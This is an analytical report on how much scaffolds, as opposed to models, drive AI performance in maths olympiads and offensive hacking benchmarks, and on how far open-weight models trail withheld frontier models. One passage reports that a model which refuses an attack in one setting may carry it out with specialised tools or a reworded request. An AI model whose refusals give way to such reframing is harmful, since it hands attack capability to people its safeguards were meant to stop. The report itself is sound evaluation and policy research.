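| Google's withheld model | no result | no result | 5 of 6 problems |

Huang and Yang give their own result as about 85.7%, but five of six is 83.3%. More importantly, MathArena got its figures by having each model write 32 solutions to a problem and pick the best in a knockout tournament that the model judged itself. People then graded the winner. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), MathArena did this four times per problem and found that it raised scores significantly. The 31.6% is therefore already the score of a model in a scaffold, and a single attempt would probably have scored lower.

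The gain of about 52 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro is therefore due to the difference between the two scaffolds, probably because they limit thinking differently. In the first, the model makes 32 separate attempts, none of them long enough for a typical Olympiad proof. Huang and Yang's loop lets it work on one proof for as long as the proof keeps improving.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to MathArena's scaffold, however. Huang and Yang ran their loop "some number of times" on each problem, with no fixed budget, so they may have used much more computing. They published every proof, but nobody had independently verified the result when Epoch AI discussed it in August 2025. Their first solutions to two problems also relied on hints to use induction on one and analytic geometry on the other. They later solved both without hints, using more computing. GPT-5 came out after the contest, so its training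 data could have included the solutions. Huang and Yang reply that this would have helped it equally in both scaffolds, though a model that partly remembers a proof may benefit more when it has many chances to repair it.

A second contest removes most of these doubts and is the best evidence in this case that a scaffold can make a very large difference. After Huang and Yang had released their code, MathArena ran it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students. It scored 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 human contestants. Huang and Yang compare this with 57.7%, or 92nd place, for what they call the base model alone, but according to MathArena's later paper, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), that score also came from a best-of-32 test. Even so, outsiders ran both systems on new problems, and changing only the scaffold raised the score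 by 37 percentage points.

The IMO results don't show how much Google's withheld model contributed, because no column of the table includes both that model and a public one. Its set-up was also complicated. Luong and Lockhart say that the model explored several solutions in parallel before combining them, that Google had trained it further on multi-step reasoning, and that it had a collection of good solutions and some general hints on IMO problems. The extra training is part of the model, while the solutions and hints are part of the scaffold. Parallel thinking could be counted as either, since it happens inside the company's service, where an outsider can't switch it off.

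We would learn little from the obvious next test, running the withheld model in Huang and Yang's scaffold, because the 2025 problems were unusually uneven in difficulty. On a scale devised by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, the five solved problems rate between 5 and 25 and the sixth rates 50. Epoch AI argues that AI systems could already solve problems as hard as the first five, and no model came close on the sixth. A moderately good system and a much better one would both have solved five. This may be why three public models with quite different scores in MathArena's test all tied in Huang and Yang's scaffold.

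Running the withheld model in MathArena's best-of-32 test would have been more informative. If it had scored 80% there, it would hardly have needed a better scaffold. A score near 35% would have meant that Google's set-up was responsible for most of the model's performance. Google gave MathArena access to its gold-medal model for the university competition, and *Beyond Benchmarks* describes tests of it alongside the two Gemini 2.5 Pro systems. But the withheld model again ran only in its own set-up. Huang and Yang also wanted to try the public version of Deep Think, but in 2025 their software couldn't connect to it and they couldn't turn off its web search.

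The Olympiad case shows that a model that wasn't withheld could also have reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. It doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was as good as Google's withheld model. The withheld model had only one submission per problem, and the exam could not have revealed a difference between the two because it had no problems of middling difficulty.

### An open-weight gold medal

A year later, an open-weight system from NVIDIA won an official gold at the 2026 IMO. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 30 of 42 points, one above the gold cutoff. The system borrowed its basic design from *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained models to write proofs, to check them and to check the checkers.

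The system used three versions of one open-weight model, Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general release and two that NVIDIA had trained further on proofs. They began with 384 attempts at each problem. Together, the two specialist versions then judged each proof 16 times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 verdicts were perfect. Otherwise, it returned the most promising proofs to the models with the criticisms, for up to eight rounds. The competition run took about 4,800 hours of computing on NVIDIA's GB200 chips, although the system had found all six of its submitted proofs after about 1,460 hours.

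NVIDIA changed both the training and the scaffold, so the medal doesn't show which of them mattered. Its tests on 30 practice problems are more informative. In this scaffold, giving one version of the model twice as many attempts helped little, but adding a second, differently trained version solved problems that the first could not.

The contest also showed that a scaffold can't filter out mistakes its checkers miss. The system's own verifiers put its score at about 32 points, as did a separate jury of AI models that Moshkov and colleagues consulted afterwards. The official graders gave it two points fewer, because both sets of AI judges had marked the third and sixth problems too generously.

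### Booz Allen's attack scaffold

The most quoted claim about scaffolds in computer security comes from Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that works for the government. Its report *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranks 18 models on a new Cyber Weapon Index, the average of two scores out of 100. One measures how well a model finds flaws in compiled programs without seeing the source code. The other measures how far it gets in taking over a simulated company network, both with and without a stolen password. Each model controls an attacking computer by itself, with no other scaffold. Booz Allen takes the results from the network's logs, not from the models' own reports.

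Claude Mythos came first with a score of 80, the average of 74 for finding flaws and 86 for the attack. Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper public model from the same company, came fifteenth with 13, from scores of 0 and 27. But when Booz Allen put "Claude Sonnet" in an attack scaffold, it "rivaled" Mythos.

Booz Allen doesn't give a score for Sonnet with the scaffold, the number of attempts or the cost. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* says the result closed a gap of 67 points, which is more than Booz Allen claimed. The discussion around the claim is about carrying out attacks, not finding flaws. If the scaffold raised Sonnet's attack score to 86 and left its score for finding flaws at 0, its index would be 43, just over half of Mythos's 80.

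Some of Sonnet's gain with the scaffold may come from fewer refusals rather than greater skill, since a refusal lowers a model's score just as a failure does. Booz Allen found that a model that refuses an attack in one setting may carry it out when it has specialised tools or a differently worded request. Whether the gain comes from skill or fewer refusals hardly matters to an attacker, but it does matter to anyone estimating what the underlying model can do.

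Booz Allen also doesn't report how Mythos does in the same scaffold. As with the Olympiad, that result might not be very informative, because Mythos already took full control in every attempt that started with a stolen password. A scaffold couldn't help it much unless the network were harder. Booz Allen hasn't tested Chinese or open-weight models in optimised scaffolds either, although it says its results strongly suggest that fully capable combinations exist. It has an interest in that view because, as The Next Web points out, it launched the index alongside a product for disrupting attacks by AI.

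Booz Allen soon published an addendum with tests of newer models, which replaces parts of the first ranking. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, reads the new charts as showing that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had joined Mythos in reliably taking over the network. He also complains that Booz Allen leaves out the costs, which are needed to judge whether such attacks are affordable. By 28 October the index covered 30 models, with Claude Opus 5 in first place, but Booz Allen (2026) was still testing them only without a scaffold.

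### The system or the model

Fort argues that the system matters more than the model because finding and repairing a flaw takes a series of different jobs: choosing which code to read, recognising the flaw, weeding out false alarms, writing a repair and perhaps building an exploit. No model was best at all the jobs he tested, so a company that combines several models with its own expertise can do better than one that relies on the most capable model for everything. Fort adds that AISLE had found over 180 confirmed flaws in more than 30 projects before the Mythos announcement, and that its best results came from models other than Anthropic's.

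AISLE's rediscovery of the FreeBSD flaw supports him. So do clearbluejar's repeated scans with AISLE's published scanner, in which small open-weight models usually found the flaw. These results are strong evidence that a good scaffold lets a cheap model find this fairly easy flaw. But nobody has published a run of Mythos Preview in the same scanner, so this comparison is incomplete too.

Some users with access to Mythos Preview also stress the scaffold. Cloudflare found that the model caught problems earlier models had missed but, according to the security training company SANS, considered the scaffold the most important part of using any model. The two findings are broadly consistent, since a company can choose its scaffold but can't change the model.

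The first reply is that stronger models need less scaffolding. Anthropic got its April results with a simple scaffold. On Booz Allen's network, Mythos did without a scaffold what Sonnet could do only with one. Other developers' models are also catching up without scaffolds. The highest attack score for a Chinese model rose from 47 in the first ranking to 70 in October, when Booz Allen tested GLM-5.3-Flash, which people can run on their own computers. Developers also train models to do what scaffolds used to do, as NVIDIA did with checking. An elaborate scaffold built this year may add little to next year's model.

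Second, some tasks remain out of reach of weaker models in any scaffold. The V8 exploits are the best example. The sixth IMO problem is another, since all three public models failed it in Huang and Yang's scaffold. Booz Allen's test on a real, previously unknown flaw in a large software library may be a third. Only Anthropic's most advanced models identified the flaw, and only Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it. But that test used no scaffold, and Booz Allen's account is confusing because it also reports a score of zero for all nine leading models in the test.

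This second argument is harder to establish than the first, because a failure only rules out the scaffolds and budgets that somebody has tried. NVIDIA let its system keep working on the sixth problem of the 2026 IMO after the contest ended. More than eight hours into the search, it produced a solution that independent mathematicians gave four points out of seven, up from one point for the solution it had submitted. Its result on the third problem did not improve. Anyone who had stopped at the deadline would have concluded that both problems were equally beyond the system's ability.

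The two positions imply different results in an experiment that tests each model in each scaffold. If the system matters more, the gap between a public model and Mythos Preview should shrink as both get better scaffolds, even on tasks where neither scores near 100%. Moving the public model from a plain scaffold to the best one should also raise scores more than replacing it with Mythos Preview in the plain scaffold. If the model matters more, the gap should persist or widen in the best scaffold. On some tasks, the weaker model should also stay at zero as its budget grows, while the stronger one succeeds with little help.

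The evidence so far suggests that the scaffold matters more than the model for recognising known kinds of flaw, because changing the scaffold took the same public models from almost never finding a flaw to finding it nearly every time. For browser exploits, the model appears to matter more, though the evidence covers only a narrow range of scaffolds. Restricting a model should therefore slow people who want to build new exploits much more than people who only want to find flaws.

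The obstacle to testing this properly is access to the withheld model rather than cost. At ExploitBench's average prices of $204 per attempt for Mythos Preview and $51 for GPT-5.5, 200 attempts in each of four cells would cost about $100,000, a thousandth of what Anthropic set aside in credits for Project Glasswing.

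## Measuring how far open models trail the frontier

Anthropic's partners have a head start on repairs only while nobody else has a model like Mythos Preview. The head start ends, at the latest, when somebody releases an equally capable open-weight model. Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, and their estimates for 2026 range from about three to ten months. Much of the variation comes from differences in what they measured.

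### Two definitions of lag

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that matched several of o1-preview's benchmark scores. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, uses this pair to illustrate two definitions of lag.

The backward-looking lag belongs to the open model. It equals the open model's release date, *D*, minus the earliest date, *T*, on which a closed model scored at least as high:

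backward-looking lag = *D* − *T*

For R1 this is 130 days, or about 4.3 months. A closed model's forward-looking lag is the time from its release until an open model first scores at least as high. For o1-preview it was also 130 days.

The two lags are equal here, but R1's measures how far behind open models were in January 2025, while o1-preview's measures how long a lead gained in September 2024 lasted. They also become known at different times. On 1 December 2024, an observer could have said only that o1-preview's lag was more than 80 days. Statisticians call this a censored observation, because the event hasn't happened yet and only a minimum is known.

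Someone who has to repair software before attackers catch up needs to know the forward-looking lag of Mythos Preview. Nearly all published estimates are backward-looking, because researchers can calculate the backward-looking lag for any open model as soon as they have tested it. Averaging only the forward-looking lags that have ended gives too low an estimate, because it leaves out the longest waits, which are still running. If open models matched two closed models after three and five months and still haven't matched another after ten, the completed lags average four months, but the average of all three will be more than six.

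A backward-looking lag also doesn't show how far closed models have moved ahead since the open model came out. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that this model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55 in October on the Intelligence Index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. Closed developers then released stronger models. By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

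Measuring the lag also requires a rule for which release date to use. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October but promised the weights only by 4 November. The later date is the right one for assessing a restriction because the model was closed until then, and using it makes the lag 12 days longer. Most people also can't run the largest open-weight models on their own computers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cites an estimate from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

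Researchers also have to decide how to measure the lag when an open model overtakes several closed ones at once. Suppose closed models first reach 40% on a test in January, 50% in April and 60% in June, and the best open model jumps from 35% to 60% in September. By the definition above, the open model's lag is three months. *How far behind are open models?* instead measures a separate lag at each threshold the open model newly reaches, with thresholds usually set every five percentage points. With the three thresholds here, the lags are eight, five and three months, or 5.3 on average. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 became the first open model to reach a threshold that a closed model had reached about ten months earlier, although K2.5 itself was less far behind than that.

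### How an index combines benchmarks

A single benchmark can't track the lag for long, because weak models score close to zero on it and a few years later strong ones all score close to 100%. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026) warn against judging all models by one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is "a product of a particular era". An index deals with this by linking easy and hard tests through models that took both.

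The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, published its method in July 2026 in an evaluation of an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses the same formula that showed how easy tests can hide the difference between two strong models, but in reverse. CAISI starts with the test results and looks for the abilities and difficulties that fit them best. Psychologists developed the method, called item response theory, for exams taken by people. If *θ* is a model's ability, *δ* a task's difficulty and *p* the model's chance of solving the task, the formula can be rearranged as

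ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *θ* − *δ*

where *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of success. The table applies it to three invented models, with the difficulty of the easy test set to zero.

| | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older closed model | 73% | not tested | 1 |
| Newer closed model | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Open model | not tested | 50% | 3 |

The newer closed model is 2 units above the easy test and 1 unit below the hard one, so the hard test is 3 units harder. The open model solves half of the hard test, so its ability equals that test's difficulty, 3. That makes it 2 units better than the older closed model, even though the two have no test in common. It should also solve about 95% of the easy test.

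Real results never fit this neatly, so CAISI chooses the values that best fit all the results together. It used 15 benchmarks and 35 models for general ability, and fitted a separate scale for hacking. On its charts, 400 points represent a tenfold increase in the odds of success, so one unit in the example is about 174 points.

The method represents a model's ability as a single number, which leaves out much of the detail in CAISI's own results. The table compares Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview on six of CAISI's benchmarks.

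| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME, school competition mathematics | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, public programming tasks | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| PortBench, unpublished programming tasks | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| CTF-Archive Diamond, hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 65.6% |
| ExploitBench, exploits for browser flaws | 21.4% | 57.2% |

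Judged by the mathematics results alone, GLM-5.2 has caught up with Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, however, Mythos Preview has about five times GLM-5.2's odds of earning each point. An index built mainly from the upper rows of this table would therefore give a much shorter lag than one built from the lower rows.

### From points to months

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points behind the best closed one. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would be a lag of about seven months, but Epoch AI reported a lag of four months.

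The difference comes from the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty in index scores by drawing random samples from its benchmark results, with repeats allowed, and recalculating every model's score from each sample. It counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. If Epoch AI instead required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the average lag would be six months.

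Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, shows how much room the 5% rule leaves. Its ECI score was 151.6, between the 150.0 of GPT-5, released in August 2025, and the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025. By these best estimates, it was at least five months behind at release. But its interval ran from 148.4 to 159.3, which was wide enough to include the score of GPT-5.5, released three days later. Because part of that uncertainty is common to all the models, Epoch AI compares them within each sample instead of checking whether their intervals overlap.

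The 5% rule is reasonable for avoiding false claims that a closed model is ahead. It's less suitable for someone planning repairs, because it treats weak evidence of a difference as no difference, which makes the lag appear shorter when scores are noisier.

### The estimates

Five more analyses apply these ideas to different data. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested open-weight models on AISI's own hacking tasks, and CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the release dates of models with equal scores on Artificial Analysis indexes. In October 2026, Epoch AI repeated its comparison with the Cyber-ECI, its index for hacking.

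| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, all scores since January 2023 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3), or 7 points |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, every day since January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11) |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
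| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4.3 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated networks, GLM-5.2 | 6.7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General benchmarks, GLM-5.2 | 6.1 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking benchmarks, GLM-5.2 | 4.3 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber-ECI, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
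| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index, Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |

Epoch AI's headline rounded its first estimate down to three months. Other estimates fall in the same range. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, an article in Tom's Hardware, takes its figure from a Mozilla report. 4o4-ai cites a study of hacking tasks that put GLM-5, an earlier model from Z.ai, 5.7 months behind. Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind on a test of interpreting photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

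GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, is the most useful case for explaining the disagreement because five of the lags in the table are for this model. They range from 3.4 to 6.7 months, so the choice of test alone can nearly double the estimate. Z.ai's own claim would make the lag even shorter, since it placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding when Opus 4.7 was two months old. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that no developer could have trained on.

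Averaging also affects the estimated lag. yaroslavvb measures each open model on the day it comes out, while Epoch AI's May estimate averages over every day from 1 January to 28 May. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out. If each new open model were three months behind on release and a better one followed every two months, the lag would climb from three months to five before each replacement and average four.

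The estimates also disagree about whether the lag is growing. *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. In yaroslavvb's data, it peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek's V3, released less than four weeks before R1, and has since fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months. Both could be right about their own data, since R1 was a reasoning model and V3 wasn't, but a trend that depends on which of the two models it starts from is weak evidence. Epoch AI's estimate rose from 3.5 months to 4, but that increase is well within the first estimate's margin of error, and the two estimates used different methods. The lag also varies a lot from one release to the next. It briefly disappeared in the summer of 2024, when Epoch AI rated Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B level with the best closed model.

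AISI reports that open models' lag behind the frontier in hacking has narrowed, from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025 to four to seven months in mid-2026. This is better evidence of a trend because the same institute ran both sets of tests, although it hasn't published the earlier results in detail. The comparison also covers the period before open developers had to catch up with Mythos Preview.

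### GLM-5.2 against Mythos Preview

AISI's lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for technically minded beginners to problems for experts with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was released on 5 February 2026. In the longer attacks on simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

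In The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 on average reached the seventh of the 32 steps with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until the eleventh, where it stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Trouble sustaining a plan might be easier to fix with a better scaffold, in which case the longer lag partly reflects AISI's simple set-up. AISI gives these results less weight because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

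AISI's range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model in the study. On short tasks, AISI judged V4-Pro comparable to Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, places V4-Pro between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, so the lag could be up to eight and a half months. In The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best hacking models of its time.

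AISI gave the models equal numbers of tokens, but an attacker is more likely to have a fixed budget. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could try V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. These extra attempts would shorten the lag, but only on tasks that V4-Pro sometimes completes.

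These lags don't measure how long open models take to match Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 70 days before GLM-5.2 came out, but GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through The Last Ones, which Mythos Preview could complete. In June 2026, the best open-weight hacking model had a backward-looking lag of four to seven months, and the forward-looking lag for Mythos Preview was at least 70 days and still growing.

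AISI warned against inferences such as adding four to seven months to 7 April and expecting an equally good open model between August and November 2026. It had measured how quickly open models followed the closed models released up to February, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were some of the largest jumps it had ever seen. After such a jump, open models have further to catch up than the earlier lags reflect.

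### Did GLM-5.3 catch up?

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, arrived near the start of that window. On 14 August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had started from the same pretrained model as GLM-5.2, so the whole gain came from about two months of further training. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports a state-of-the-art score on the CyberGym benchmark, ahead of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. If that score meant GLM-5.3 was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, the forward-looking lag of Mythos Preview would have ended after less than five months.

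A lead on CyberGym is weak evidence of that. The benchmark gives a model descriptions of 1,507 old flaws, and for each one the model has to write an input that crashes the faulty version of the program but not the repaired one. The model is told what to look for, although Z.ai calls this vulnerability discovery. It also doesn't have to turn the crash into a working attack, the skill in which Mythos Preview was furthest ahead.

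CyberGym is also too easy for the best models, which succeed more than 95% of the time when any crash counts. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the benchmark's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, which would cap scores at about 95%. It suspects the real cap is lower, because the instructions don't make it clear that only the described flaw counts. Differences between the best models' scores may therefore mostly reflect how each model interpreted the instructions.

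Z.ai has also published two different scores for GLM-5.3. The vendor blog EvoLink points out that the announcement gives 84.5% and the Chinese documentation 83.5%, and the lower score would put GLM-5.3 behind Mythos 5. The difference is about 15 of the 1,507 flaws. With that many flaws, a score near 84% has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points from chance alone, so neither score would establish which model is better.

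On the Cyber-ECI, which combines many tests, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model in October but trailed the closed frontier by six to seven months. Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released on 5 February, best fit that gap. They came out 6.2 months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and 6.7 months before the date it had set for releasing the weights. If Epoch AI instead counted back from its publication date of 16 October, GPT-5.4, released in March, would be the likelier match. All three closed models came out before Mythos Preview.

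Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI puts GLM-5.3 level with Opus 4.6, but AISI and CAISI had already put GLM-5.2 at that level. These results can both be right because most of the Cyber-ECI's benchmarks are about building exploits, while AISI's short tasks cover a broader range of hacking skills. GLM-5.2 might well have scored below Opus 4.6 on the Cyber-ECI.

Z.ai's other claims are compatible with GLM-5.3 still trailing Mythos Preview. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, so doubling that would give about 43%, slightly more than GPT-5.5's 40.7% in the same test. Matching Mythos Preview's 57.2% would require 2.7 times GLM-5.2's score. So GLM-5.3 was probably close to the best public closed models of the spring at building exploits, but still behind Mythos Preview. By 16 October, the forward-looking lag of Mythos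 Preview had reached 192 days (6.3 months) and had probably not ended.

Raschka's 93-day figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't change this, because the Progress Index measures general ability. An open model can be three months behind on that index and much further behind at building exploits.

### Which way the errors point

If open developers tune their models to public benchmarks more than closed developers do, those benchmarks make the lag look shorter than it is. *How far behind are open models?* found that the lag was nearly twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones, probably because open developers let test questions into their training data or train on very similar tasks. The paper suggests that the lag in everyday work is probably longer still, since large closed developers learn from many paying customers and may care less about benchmark scores.

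Some of that difference between public and private benchmarks may have other causes. OpenAI had most of the FrontierMath problems, and closed developers receive the ARC-AGI questions through their services whenever someone tests their models, so closed models may have had an advantage on both. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret also tend to run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, whose software can slightly degrade a model without anyone noticing. All of these would exaggerate the lag on private benchmarks. On some public benchmarks, developers reported their own open models' scores, which would make the lag look smaller there.

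Weak elicitation of open models makes the lag look longer. AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it didn't adapt its set-up to them. CAISI took more care with GLM-5.2, downloading the weights, using Z.ai's recommended settings and checking that it could reproduce two of the company's published scores. For mathematics it also used Z.ai's few lines of instructions for formatting the answer, and the model scored 5–10% lower without them. An attacker who works with one model for weeks will find many such improvements, so the lag may be shorter in practice than in a standard test.

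Random error in scores also tends to lengthen the measured lag. The first model to reach a threshold is often one whose score happened to be too high, and the more models a group enters, the more its best score will be inflated on average. If every ECI score had a random error of 2 points, the best score among five equally good closed models would be 2.3 points too high on average, compared with 1.1 points for the better of two equally good open models. This 1.2-point difference would add about a month to the lag at the usual rate of 14 points a year.

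Untested models can bias the estimated lag in either direction. In October 2025, Epoch AI thought that the current gap looked larger than it was because it didn't yet have enough results to score the newest open models. Closed models that outsiders can't test can make the gap look smaller than it is. Epoch AI leaves models with too few public results out of the index, and acknowledges that closed developers don't always release their best models.

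That last omission matters most for a restricted capability, because it leaves out the models whose lead people most want to measure. Even for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did announce, these calculations start late. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, so a lag counted from 7 April leaves out six weeks in which the company already had much of the capability. If a developer never mentions a model, outsiders have no date from which to measure the lag.

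## How restricted capabilities reach others

Other developers can match a withheld model by developing their own independently or by training one on a better model's outputs. People can also access the withheld model through stolen weights or someone else's account. Anthropic's restriction makes it harder to train on Mythos Preview's outputs or use the model without permission, but it doesn't stop a rival from developing a comparable model independently.

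### Independent development

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, far too soon to have trained it in response. Both companies had been making general-purpose models better at writing code and at working for long periods without help, and both ended up with models that could build exploits. Any developer that does the same with enough computing power can expect a similar result.

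An announcement can still speed rivals up, because they learn from it that a goal is within reach. The best example is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as air and water move. The proof, which OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026, showed that a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in finite time when a suitable outside force acts on it. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI started on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. Roughly 10,000 agents, all running an unreleased model, worked on the proof at a cost in the "millions of dollars". By 6 September OpenAI had finished it and checked it in Lean, according to a company statement that Willison quotes.

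The rumour was partly wrong. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out friction inside the fluid. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed the rumour had prompted the attempt. He said the company was curious whether its own models could do what Anthropic's had supposedly done.

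A rumour can have this effect because large attempts are expensive and a company can't try everything. Suppose an attempt costs $5 million, success would be worth $20 million, and the model would succeed half the time if the problem is within its reach. Researchers who see a 20% chance that it is within reach should expect a return of 0.2 × 0.5 × $20 million, or $2 million, and leave the problem alone. If a rumour raises their estimate to 80%, even without telling them anything about how to solve the problem, the expected return rises to $8 million and the attempt is worth making.

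It is harder to establish that OpenAI learned nothing more than that. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that the company had found out about the pair's progress and adopted their method. The shared method is weak evidence of copying, because two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, developed it first. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says that the proofs differ significantly and that the company saw none of the pair's work before they released it. But according to The Next Web, Buckmaster says he and Alpöge had been entering drafts of their work into OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI said de-identified data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped its models, but that it couldn't rule this out.

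### Simultaneous discoveries

Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs of VP ≠ VNP about four hours apart (张, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*). OpenAI almost certainly could not have read Anthropic's paper, worked out its own proof and translated it into Lean in that time.

The theorems also differ. Anthropic proved that computing the permanent takes at least exp(*c*(log *n*)<sup>4/3</sup>) steps, for some constant *c*. OpenAI proved a lower bound of the same form with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than any polynomial, since *n*<sup>*k*</sup> is exp(*k* log *n*), but Anthropic's is stronger. A company that had copied Anthropic's paper would be unlikely to publish a weaker theorem.

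On first reading, Aaronson (2026) thought the techniques looked similar. Both proofs compress the computation and finish with diagonalisation, which means constructing an object that differs from every item on a list. This similarity is weak evidence of a common origin, because diagonalisation is one of the oldest methods in the field. A shared unusual step would be better evidence. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes one candidate, in which Anthropic's proof adapts a tool called the asymptotic spectrum to split the problem into two cases, and needs diagonalisation for only one of them. The Chinese report by 张 mentions differences at some key steps but doesn't list them.

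If each company had picked its release day at random from the second half of 2026, there would have been about a 1 in 184 chance of the dates matching. Most likely, one release prompted the other, or both companies had recently started using stronger models. The four-hour gap therefore measures how quickly OpenAI published, but the two models may have found their proofs weeks apart.

VP ≠ VNP was one such case that autumn. Another came in October, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time any computer needs to solve certain logic puzzles. Самойлова (2026), in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, described the two results as independent.

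People can work separately and still depend on the same sources. On 23 July Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai posted a proof about unclonable encryption, a quantum method that should stop an eavesdropper from making two readable copies of a message. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, posted a proof of the same result three hours and eighteen minutes later. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* reports that neither team knew about the other. Ananth and Sahai used software that helps models pursue and criticise possible solutions, while Ragavan directed a model himself in two-hour stretches. But both teams had heard of the problem at the same talk that month and credited the central idea to the same model, which Scientific American identifies as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra.

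The two companies' models differ, but they too share a lot, including the published literature and broadly similar training methods. The coincidences are still useful for forecasting how long a restriction will last, because if shared inputs made a discovery possible, anyone else with those inputs can probably make it too. They are much weaker evidence of what a developer with a tenth of the computing power could do.

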